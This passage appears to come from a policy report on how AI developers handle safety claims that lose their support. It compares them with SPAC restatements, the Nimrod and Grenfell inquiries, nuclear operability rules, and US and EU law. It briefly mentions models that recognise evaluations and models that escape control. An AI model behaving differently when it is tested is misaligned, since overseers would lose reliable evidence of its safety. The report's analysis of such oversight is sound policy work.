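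Most of these companies seem to have suffered little individually. By late June, Harwood and colleagues knew of only one class action over the warrants. In Bloomberg's *SPACs Churn Out Restatements Again to Correct Accounting*, Douglas Ellenoff, a lawyer who had worked on SPAC deals for more than 20 years, said the first round cost the industry millions in fees but didn't "tank stock prices or scuttle deals". Ellenoff made a living from such deals, but a SPAC fund manager also called the episode "nothing more than a speed bump" in BNN Bloomberg's *Audited SPAC Statements Should No Longer Be Relied Upon*.

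Some companies that had already merged with a SPAC and had real businesses were exceptions. The one class action was against the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. The plaintiffs said its shares had fallen more than 9% when it announced its restatement. The D&O Diary's *Virgin Galactic Hit with Securities Suit Over SPAC Warrant Accounting Issue* (2021) notes that the company postponed its results at the same time, which may have caused part of the fall. In December, shares in the office company WeWork fell 5.2% in after-hours trading when it announced a restatement and a material weakness, Audit Analytics reported.

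SPACs are a weak test of whether firms are punished for admitting mistakes. Before a merger, a SPAC is mostly cash from its share sale, held in a trust account and invested in government debt. Shareholders can get their money back if they don't like the proposed merger (Peters, 2022, *The Rise and Fall of SPACs*). The share price therefore has little room to fall, whatever mistakes the SPAC's accountants make. Reclassifying its warrants also had no effect on its cash.

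A similar wave in 2005 provides better evidence because it involved ordinary companies such as Starbucks and Gap. More than 300 companies restated their accounts after SEC staff clarified the rules on leases. Scholz found that their average abnormal return was 0.002%, indistinguishable from zero, in a year when restatements that affected revenue lowered share prices by about 3%. Investors may have seen the corrections coming. They may also have blamed the unclear rule rather than individual companies. An accounting professor drew a similar contrast between the SPACs' shared error and a single company's mistake, telling Bloomberg Law, "It's not like somebody intentionally misstated their earnings."

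Another reason, on this model, is that after the SEC's statement investors knew every company with the common kind of warrant had been told to check, so none could pass for a company that hadn't noticed. A notice also revealed almost nothing about the company that filed it, because its competitors were filing the same one. Much of the worry about going first goes away when a regulator prompts every affected company at once.

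Part of the cost still fell on the industry as a whole. New SPACs stopped almost completely for a time, although S&P Global's *Accounting issue opens 'Pandora's box' of possible SPAC financial restatements* (2021) attributes this to investor fatigue as well as the SEC. AI developers might fear a similar freeze if they all withdrew a claim in the same week. Whether that would be bad depends on whether customers had been relying on the claim for good reason.

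An arrangement like this could work in AI when several developers use the same test. An outside evaluator or a regulator would announce that the test is saturated, and each developer that had relied on it would have a few days to withdraw its claim or show what other evidence supports it. The announcement has to come from someone with authority. The SPACs had used the same accounting for years and changed it only when the SEC made them.

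Mass withdrawals can also become a formality. Many of the SPACs used much the same words to promise that they would fix their weak controls through better access to accounting literature and more contact with outside experts. Ellenoff called the second round "a waste of time". Losing a shared test may matter much more for some models than for others, so each developer would still have to give a new estimate for its own model.

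## What happens when an unsupported claim stays in force? Evidence from engineering

Studies of restated accounts measure what a company loses by admitting an error. They provide little evidence of how staying silent harms other people, because a wrong profit figure rarely injures anyone. Accident inquiries examine that harm directly, and the rules for nuclear plants address whether a plant can keep running safely after its operator admits it can no longer support a safety claim.

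### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane that had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe carrying very hot air, in a compartment the crew couldn't get to.

Nothing on the Nimrod may well have been broken. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, explains that the fuel most likely overflowed from a valve onto a pipe, both of which were working as designed. Ordinary maintenance would not have found such a fault. Someone had to study the design, and the Nimrod had a safety case for that purpose.

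The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The safety case actually produced took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and thought they were writing down something everyone already knew.

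Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it looked. The manufacturer did not fit permanent mid-air refuelling equipment until about 1989, so at most half of those years covered the danger that probably destroyed the plane. The RAF's Nimrods were also getting old, and it had been flying them harder since the late 1990s.

The assumption also left errors in the safety case that a visit to the aircraft could have corrected:

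| What the safety case said | What *MASSC Issue 3* reports |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment had no such equipment |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

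If the claimed leak rate applied to a whole aircraft, it would take about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously to produce 30 leaks a year. The RAF's records therefore already contradicted the claim when it was made.

An unsupported claim like this can do more harm than a blank space. According to the manual, the imaginary fire equipment gave readers a reason to stop thinking about fire.

### Who knew about the open hazards

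BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe, was in both groups. What happened next depended on what each organisation knew:

| Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Gave the impression in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open |
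| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Did not read the reports carefully, accepted the work and later rated H73 "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |
| Crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base | Very few knew that the safety case existed |

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the customer signed off the work during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. According to the review, this should have been a "wake up call".

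BAE responded to the review that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Investigators had little wreckage to examine and can't be certain where the fuel came from, but that uncertainty doesn't change how many hazards BAE left open or what it told its customer.

The Nimrod case shows that caveats may not correct a misleading overall message. A careful reader of BAE's reports could have found the open hazards, but the people who approved the work relied on the overall message that it was complete. Anthropic's February summary table had a milder form of this problem. BAE's conduct was much worse because it concealed the extent of the open hazards when it handed over the work.

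Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Adopting a suggestion from two safety engineers at the University of York, he said a risk case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should identify what still needs fixing. That would put any unresolved problems in the main claim, where readers could hardly miss them. He still considers safety cases "invaluable" if used properly.

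### Flying on after the crash

The RAF did not ground its Nimrods after the accident. AIN (2008) reports that the RAF suspended mid-air refuelling and stopped using some of the hot-air systems. Suspending refuelling removed the most likely source of the fuel, and turning off those systems reduced the chance that something would ignite it.

A coroner wanted the whole fleet grounded until the RAF had completed certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected this, saying the coroner had misunderstood the British standard that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". He had promised to issue an interim report if he came to doubt that the fleet was safe to fly, and he never issued one.

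Nimrods had flown with permanent refuelling equipment for about 17 years before the first fire, so the lack of a second in those three years is weak evidence that the fleet could fly safely. The better evidence is that the RAF had dealt with the known way for a fire to start.

If the ministry's team had treated H73 as unresolved in 2004, it could have taken these precautions before the crash, suspending refuelling and turning off the hot pipe until engineers had studied the hazard. That would have limited how long a Nimrod could stay in the air, which mattered over Afghanistan, but the RAF later accepted that limit anyway. People who argue that admitting a gap would be too disruptive often have a complete shutdown in mind, when limiting one dangerous activity might be enough.

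### Kingspan's 2005 fire test

Kingspan sold K15, a foam insulation board for outside walls. In Britain, a wall on a building taller than 18 metres could qualify by passing BS 8414, a test in which engineers build a full section of wall and simulate a fire bursting out of a window. A pass applies only to walls built the same way with the same materials.

A wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation passed a fire test in 2005. According to Passive House Plus' *Grenfell inquiry hears of damning test culture*, the wall's outer cladding was cement fibre, which doesn't burn, and a lawyer for survivors of the Grenfell Tower fire said that nobody could buy that combination commercially. Kingspan changed K15's formulation a year later but kept using the old result to promote K15 for tall buildings, without explaining in its marketing that the pass covered only one design of wall.

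The claim was therefore too broad from the start, because it applied a result for one wall to many other walls. After 2006 it also applied a result for the old foam to the new foam. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it cites one version's test results for a later version.

In 2020, Kingspan withdrew the report on the 2005 test, about 14 years after the product changed and three years after the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people. It also withdrew two reports from 2014, because the K15 tested did not adequately represent the product on sale.

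Even then, Kingspan did not concede that its claims had been false. Its *Module 2 Oral Submission* (2020) admits "process shortcomings" in all three tests but says that tests in 2015, 2016 and after the fire "supported and validated" the original claims. Kingspan was confident that no wall relying on the three tests had been less safe as a result.

Even if Kingspan is right about those walls, its customers had no good grounds for relying on the claims until the later tests. The later passes still can't support the general claim that K15 suited tall buildings, because each also covers only one wall design.

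The official inquiry was much harsher. Fox and O'Reilly report in *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* that the inquiry found Kingspan had "knowingly" created a "false market in insulation" from 2005 onwards. K15 is therefore a poor guide to how honest developers behave when a test stops working, but it is more useful for seeing what happens while a weak claim remains in force.

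### How a weak claim spreads

Kingspan's K15 insulation did little to spread the fire at Grenfell Tower. Kingspan says K15 made up 5% of the tower's insulation and that the builders used it without the company's knowledge. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) confirms that the tower contained little K15. The inquiry still examined the product closely because the way Kingspan tested and marketed it had encouraged unethical practices among other suppliers.

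One of those suppliers, Celotex, made most of the tower's insulation. According to the law firm Beale & Co's summary of the inquiry's account, Celotex believed it was losing business to Kingspan because it had no product for buildings over 18 metres, and decided to copy Kingspan's approach if that was the only way to get a usable test result. This is the reverse of the earlier problem of going first, because a company that keeps an unsupported claim can take customers from its competitors, who then have a reason to lower their own standards.

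The organisations that should have checked the claim relied on it too. The National House Building Council (NHBC), which inspects and insures new homes, uncritically accepted what Kingspan said about K15. An official-looking certificate for the product referred buyers to Kingspan for advice. A builder who consulted Kingspan, the certificate and the NHBC would have seemed to have three independent sources, but the certificate and the NHBC both relied on Kingspan.

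Test results can also be reused without the warning they need. In March 2014, the testing laboratory BRE tested another wall containing K15, and flames rose above the test rig after 43 minutes. The wall failed, but BRE's written report did not make this clear. Construction Management's *Grenfell* reports that the document was later used to support 29 desktop studies, in which engineers judge on paper whether an untested wall would pass. To undo the damage, Kingspan would have had to withdraw the document and trace all 29 studies. Similarly, an AI developer that withdrew a model's safety report would have to find every company that had cited it in its own safety report.

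The panels that did most to spread the Grenfell fire had a similar history. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had an earlier panel tested in 1997. From about 2000 it sold a new panel with a different plastic core and different coatings, so the old results no longer applied. In July 2006, its British sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues about this. He admitted that Arconic had been giving customers certificates for the wrong product to see if they would accept them, and worried that this was misleading the market.

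Arconic supplied a newer certificate, obtained in 2008, for the Grenfell project, so the 1997 test did not lead directly to the panels' use on the tower. But Southgate's email shows that a company insider can recognise that a claim has lost its support long before outsiders do. If companies had been required to publish such discoveries, customers would have had the warning 11 years before the fire.

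### Running a reactor with a faulty part

Nuclear plants have thousands of parts, and at any time some of them don't meet every requirement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) neither orders a shutdown for each fault nor lets plants carry on as if nothing were wrong. *Operability Determinations* (2019), a chapter of the NRC's manual for inspectors, covers equipment that has a known problem but may still do its job. The NRC still listed that edition in 2026.

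The rules have long covered two kinds of problem, degraded conditions and nonconforming ones. Becht's *Evaluation of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions* quotes a definition under which a condition is degraded when equipment's "qualification" or "functional capability" is reduced, for example by corrosion or improper maintenance. Qualification is the evidence that the equipment would work in an accident, so a part can count as degraded because that evidence has weakened. A nonconforming part fails to meet a requirement the plant has agreed to, perhaps because someone installed the wrong model.

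The process has four steps:

1. **Record the problem.** Whoever finds it enters it in the plant's fault-tracking system, even if the equipment still runs.
2. **Judge the safety function.** A senior licensed operator decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the equipment can still do the specific safety job the plant's licence depends on.
3. **Set limits.** If the answer is no, the operator declares the equipment inoperable, and the licence sets a deadline for restoring it or shutting down the reactor. If the answer is yes, the reactor can keep running, with interim measures where needed, such as posting a worker to open a valve by hand.
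4. **Schedule the repair.** The plant gives priority to the equipment that matters most to safety, and repeats the judgment if new information arrives.

Suppose a pump has to deliver 1,000 litres of water a minute to cool the reactor in an accident, and the plant's operator has promised the NRC 1,200. If the pump delivers 1,100 in a test, it is nonconforming but still operable, so the reactor can run while the operator arranges a repair. If it delivers only 950, it is inoperable and the operator has to meet the deadline, which is often 72 hours for equipment of this kind.

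Suppose the test gave 1,100, but engineers discover that the flow meter could be wrong by 150 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 950 to 1,250. The pump probably works, but this test no longer shows it, much as a saturated test no longer shows that a model is safe. The operator has to decide whether other evidence, such as last month's test with a different meter, gives reasonable assurance. If it doesn't, the pump counts as inoperable even though nobody has shown that it is broken.

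Plants have a similar rule for a required test they discover they missed. They usually get 24 hours, or the normal interval between tests if that is longer, to run the test before they must treat the equipment as failing its requirements. If they take more than 24 hours, they must also assess the risk.

"Operable but degraded" is thus a recognised status between fully assured and shut down. It requires more than a caveat, because the plant must keep a record, justify its judgment and fix the problem, and government inspectors can check all of this. It also costs far less than stopping the reactor at every doubt. AI developers' interim safeguards, such as those Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, serve a similar purpose, but no outside regulator enforces them.

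### Where the nuclear rules fall short

The judgment in the second step is the hardest part. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a nonprofit that has long pressed for stricter nuclear safety, explains in *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* that the answer is easy when a part listed in the licence is clearly broken, but otherwise often much less clear. When the regulator, the NRC, issued guidance on the subject in 1991, it acknowledged that its own inspectors had been applying the rules differently.

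The plant's employees make the first decision, and a shutdown costs their employer a lot of money. NRC inspectors review some of these decisions, choosing them partly by how important the equipment is to safety, so a poor judgment about a minor part may go unnoticed.

The rules also start from a presumption that equipment works until there is information to the contrary, which is reasonable for a pump that passed its test last month. This presumption is the opposite of Barrett and colleagues' strict rule for unresolved doubts about AI models. No one has already established that a new AI model is safe, so a developer that presumed safety would be assuming what it needs to show.

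The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident after the NRC let its owner postpone an inspection. In late 2001 the NRC suspected that parts of the reactor had cracked and wanted it shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC agreed to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for effectively demanding proof of danger before ordering a shutdown, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. Although this was a decision about an inspection date rather than an ordinary operability decision, the NRC faced the same question of who had the burden of proof.

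AI developers could copy the nuclear procedure more easily than the engineering judgment behind it. Engineers can compare a pump's measured flow with the flow an accident would require. Nobody can yet say how reluctant a model must be to help with a weapon, or measure how reluctant it is. A developer could still record the problem, limit the model's use and set a deadline, but its "reasonable assurance" would rest on much weaker evidence than a plant operator's.

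### The weak claims nobody investigates

We can't infer from the Nimrod how often a weak safety claim leads to harm, because governments hold inquiries into disasters, not into aircraft that had equally bad safety cases but flew until retirement.

Bad safety cases seem to be common. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases in general, and an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard similar complaints about the railways. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, Britain's workplace safety regulator has reviewed many safety cases and found that the poor ones contain unjustified assumptions and assertions in place of arguments, and miss some major hazards. Most of the systems involved presumably never had a catastrophe.

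To see what researchers would need to know, suppose that 400 of 1,000 systems have weak safety cases and that a weak case doubles the chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 1%.

| Safety case | Systems | Disasters | No disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 400 | 4 | 396 |
| Sound | 600 | 3 | 597 |

Inquiries would find a weak safety case behind four of the seven disasters. That count alone is little evidence that weak cases raise the risk, because if four sevenths of all systems had weak cases, the disasters would show the same share even if weak cases had no effect. To find the true doubling of risk, researchers have to compare the odds of a weak case among disasters (four to three) with the odds among all systems (two to three).

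Nobody has good figures for all systems. Habli (2020) warns that developers of safety-case methods risk "a crisis of legitimacy" unless they have trustworthy evidence that the methods work and are worth their cost.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Investigators who know that a fire destroyed the plane will read every sentence about fire with suspicion, and they could probably find errors in any document of that length. BAE had also left 40% of the hazards open, which makes it less striking that H73 was one of them.

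But inquiries don't need a comparison group to trace how a particular fault contributed to an accident. The Nimrod's safety case named the hazard that probably killed the crew (H73), wrongly stated that the compartment had fire equipment, and ended with a rating of "Tolerable". A proper study of H73 would very likely have led to the precautions that the RAF took later. The accident is good evidence that a weak claim can lead to deaths, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

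The inquiry studied K15 even though it played little part in the fire, so the claim about it is closer to a weak claim that did no direct harm. Kingspan may even be right that the walls were safe. The claim still influenced a competitor and an insurer, and that harm would not appear in a count of fires.

Records from nuclear plants can help researchers avoid the selection problem because plants record faults before anyone knows how they will turn out. Researchers can follow all the parts that operators judged degraded but operable and count how many later failed. If AI developers published a dated notice whenever a safety claim lost its support, researchers could track the affected AI models in the same way, including those that turned out to be harmless.

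## Does the law favour a labelled best guess over a weak claim?

Researchers could learn from dated withdrawal notices, but people suing the developers could also quote them. US law mostly favours a labelled best guess when a developer first publishes a statement, but it gives the developer much less reason to withdraw an older claim that was sound at the time. The European Union does expect developers to update such claims, though mainly for its regulator.

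### Advertisers need a reasonable basis

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that companies need "a reasonable basis for advertising claims before they are disseminated". A company that makes an objective claim about its product implies that it has good grounds for the claim, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. A company that lacks them therefore breaks the law even if its claim is true.

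If a company mentions a kind of evidence in an advertisement, as in "tests prove", it must have that evidence. If it mentions none, the FTC decides how much evidence it needs by weighing six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable.

These factors conflict for the claim "the catastrophic risk from this model is very low". The harm from a false claim could be enormous, so the developer should need strong evidence. But that evidence is very expensive, and some experts, such as Westover, doubt that anyone knows how to produce it. A developer could argue that it did everything experts can reasonably ask. A critic could answer that a company shouldn't advertise a claim that nobody can show to be true.

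The FTC may consider evidence that emerges after a claim when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the original evidence was adequate, and how broad an order to impose. Later proof doesn't excuse the company, but the FTC thinks it is often inappropriate to pursue a claim that has since proved true. If this doctrine applied to Anthropic's February claim about automated research, the FTC could still ask what evidence Anthropic had in February, but it would have less reason to act because later evidence led METR to agree with the claim.

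The doctrine may not apply to many safety reports. A sentence in a long technical document might not count as advertising, though the same sentence on a sales page probably would. "Very low" may also be too vague to count as an objective claim.

A developer can much more easily defend saying "Our best guess is that the risk is low, and we lack adequate evidence", because it has told readers not to assume it has the usual evidence. But this protects the developer only if readers notice the admission. The FTC expects a company to have whatever support an advertisement "actually communicates to consumers", so a developer that puts "low risk" in the headline and the admission in small print may still need the evidence that the headline implies.

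### When an opinion misleads investors

An S-1 like Anthropic's is a registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if such a filing misstates an important fact or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The leading case on opinions in these filings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

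The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. In the Court's example, a chief executive says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available on the market." That statement is true if the executive believes it, even if a competitor has secretly done better, and untrue if the executive doesn't. A company could also be liable for a false statement of fact within an opinion, such as a claim to hold a patent it doesn't have.

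But a sincere opinion can still mislead investors about its basis. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, investors will probably assume that it did. A company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, though. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company can leave out the doubts.

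A developer takes a greater legal risk by saying "the risk is very low" than "we believe the risk is very low", because a court might treat the first as a statement of fact. Even with "we believe", investors could reasonably expect the developer to have a working test or equally good evidence. A developer that relied on a saturated test without mentioning the saturation would be exposed to liability. One with several other strong lines of evidence would be closer to the company with six approving lawyers.

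Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. This matched its central estimate but left out its private doubt. The statement would have been a hard case if it had appeared in a registration statement, because the Court expects an opinion to fairly match what the company knows.

A labelled best guess is safer here as well. The Court said that a company can avoid liability for an omission by giving the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. It also said that readers assume more research lies behind a precise statement than a vague one. A developer that puts the chance of danger at "about 20%" should therefore explain that the figure is largely a judgment.

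| Statement | FTC advertising rule | *Omnicare* |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is very low", without good evidence | Unlawful even if the risk is very low | Not false if the risk is very low, but misleading if investors would expect better evidence |
| "The risk is very low", based on a sound test that later stops working | Lawful at first, but new advertisements need new support | Lawful under Section 11, which looks at the day the filing took effect |
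| "Our best guess is that the risk is low, and we lack adequate evidence" | Lawful if it is sincere and readers notice the admission | Lawful if it is sincere and the company isn't hiding worse news |

### Correcting and updating

US courts distinguish two possible duties that a company owes investors after making a statement. The duty to correct, which courts widely accept, applies when the statement was wrong when the company made it and the company finds out later. Courts disagree about whether there is also a duty to update, which would apply when the statement was right at first but later events made it misleading.

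The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a duty to update in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995). Two years later, the appeals court in Philadelphia let a claim based on that duty go ahead in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats*. Quaker had told investors that it aimed to keep its debt below about 70% of its total capital, then arranged to buy the drinks company Snapple in a deal that raised the figure to about 80%. Even the Philadelphia court applies the duty narrowly, and it held in another 1997 case that a company need not update an ordinary earnings forecast.

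Suppose the developer of Model B finds in September that a scoring error in June hid several of the model's successes. The published scores were wrong from the start, so the developer would have to correct them if they mattered to investors. Now suppose the scores were right, but someone has since built tools that let Model B do things it couldn't do in June. The developer would have to disclose this only if it had a duty to update.

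A saturated test can fall into either group. If Model B had already saturated the test in June and the developer reported that it had not, the developer has an error to correct. Suppose instead that the developer wrote in June that "our models" pose very low risk, then released a stronger model that saturates the test. The June statement has become misleading, but in Chicago the developer could probably leave it unchanged.

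These duties protect investors, not customers. Many US states also require manufacturers to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale. But this duty usually applies only if the manufacturer knows, or has good reason to know, of a substantial risk. A developer that has only lost its evidence of safety could argue that it has discovered no danger.

For company accounts, the SEC avoids much of this uncertainty by requiring an Item 4.02 notice. It has no equivalent for safety claims.

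### California's rule on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, directly addresses safety claims by AI developers. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from publishing a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models. The ban also covers statements about how the developer manages that risk.

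The law has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the statement must meet both conditions. Staff who sincerely believe that a model is safe meet the first, but if they know their only test is saturated, saying "the risk is very low" may not be reasonable. A labelled best guess should easily qualify if the developer believes it and describes the evidence accurately.

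The exception depends on the circumstances in which the developer made the statement. A claim that was reasonable in June therefore seems to stay protected after its support fails in September, at least until the developer repeats it. The law does not expressly require the developer to withdraw it.

A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially changed model. It can include the summary in the safety document it already publishes. If the evidence weakens but the model stays the same, there is no new release to trigger this requirement.

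A large developer could tell the state of California about a new doubt while its customers still read the old safety claim. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Employees can also reveal a problem, because the law protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the state's attorney general. Colin Southgate's warning at Arconic stayed inside the company. An AI safety researcher in a similar position could now go to the state if the company kept publishing a claim the researcher reasonably believed was misleading.

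The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic made in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. According to the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill.

Some important safety claims may also fall outside the law. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, certain serious acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. For example, the law might not cover a claim that automated research won't upset the balance of power between countries.

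Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer can identify a substantial catastrophic risk and still have no duty under the law to reduce it. The group campaigns for stricter AI laws, but its reading is largely right. A developer must follow its own published safety policy, so it has to act only if that policy requires it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy shows how much a developer can change such a policy.

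### New York's law from January

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as in California.

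The main difference for withdrawals may be who writes the detailed rules. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act, and a new office there can write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers. If its powers prove broad enough, it could tell developers what to do when they can no longer support a published risk assessment, without waiting for the legislature.

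Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress or a court could. California's law also does not apply wherever federal law overrides it.

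### Europe's duty to update

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on safety claims that have lost their support. Developers who sign it submit a report on each of their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office. In the report they must justify accepting the model's risks and describe foreseeable conditions (defeaters) under which that justification would no longer hold.

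A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a listed condition coming true, a change in the model or its use, a serious incident, and developments that undermine the validity of the developer's tests. A saturated test, or evidence that a model recognises tests, could therefore require an update even if the model is no more dangerous than before. Microsoft's proposed trigger, a shift in the model's "risk profile", might not have covered either case.

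The developer sends the update to the AI Office, normally within five business days of completing it. Developers publish a summary of a report or an update only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details, so a customer might never learn that the developer had told the regulator about a broken test.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But signing is a convenient way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

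| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer report lost support? | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not expressly | The state, if it appears in an internal-use summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | May depend on future rules | May depend on future rules |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for developers who signed | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |

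### The FTC starts asking questions

The FTC also began investigating the largest AI companies in the summer of 2026, confirmed the investigation in September, and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that each company received a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

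The FTC asked for marketing materials along with records of incidents and safeguards, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. But it had already asked AI companies about their public statements in September 2025, when it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they told users and parents about possible harms. A subpoena is only a demand for information, and the FTC may be more interested in privacy or harm to individual users than in claims about catastrophes.

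The investigation also included METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). If evaluators come to expect subpoenas, they may become more cautious about publishing opinions on a developer's evidence. That would be a loss, because METR's reviews revealed more about the weaknesses in Anthropic's claims than Anthropic's public reports did.

States are investigating as well. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of its chatbot's users, days after the company filed for a share sale.

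No court appears to have decided whether a developer had adequate support for a claim about catastrophic risk. The FTC has brought easier cases against smaller companies. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sells security scanners to schools, of making false claims about how well its AI detected weapons. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had put the figure at 53%. Investigators can check claims like these by running the product many times, but they can't check a claim that "catastrophic risk is very low" that way.

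The FTC's earlier experience is also a mild reason not to ask every developer at once whether its safety claims still have support. The agency used to send whole industries the same demands for evidence, in what it called "rounds". By 1984 it had concluded that these were costly and achieved little more than investigating companies individually. However, the rounds covered all sorts of advertisements, and a question about one test that everybody knows is saturated would be much narrower.

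### Does liability make developers say less?

Omnicare warned the Supreme Court that companies would stop sharing opinions if investors could sue over the basis for them. The Court saw no reason to expect this. Companies were already liable for misleading facts in these filings, and nothing indicated that this had stopped useful disclosures. Sellers also have a strong incentive to talk about their products.

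That last argument works for claims that help a company sell something, but it is much weaker for an admission that a safety test no longer works, which a company may be happy to leave out.

The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* makes a broader case against strict rules on evidence. It describes how advertisements about the health benefits of cereals led competitors to publicise the nutritional value of their own products. Little harm would have followed if the health claims had been wrong, so demanding stronger evidence could have done the public more harm than good. Heritage favours looser regulation in general, but weighing harms against benefits is sensible. For claims about catastrophic AI risk, the same reasoning supports stricter rules, since a mistake could do enormous harm.

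Whether liability silences developers depends largely on whether courts treat a labelled guess more leniently than a weak claim. Suppose a weak claim brings a developer 5 in extra sales and a labelled guess brings 2. The developer has a 10% chance of paying damages for the weak claim but only a 1% chance for the guess. The table shows the developer's average gain from each, using invented figures.

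| Damages | Weak claim | Labelled guess | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 60 | −1 | 1.4 | 0 |
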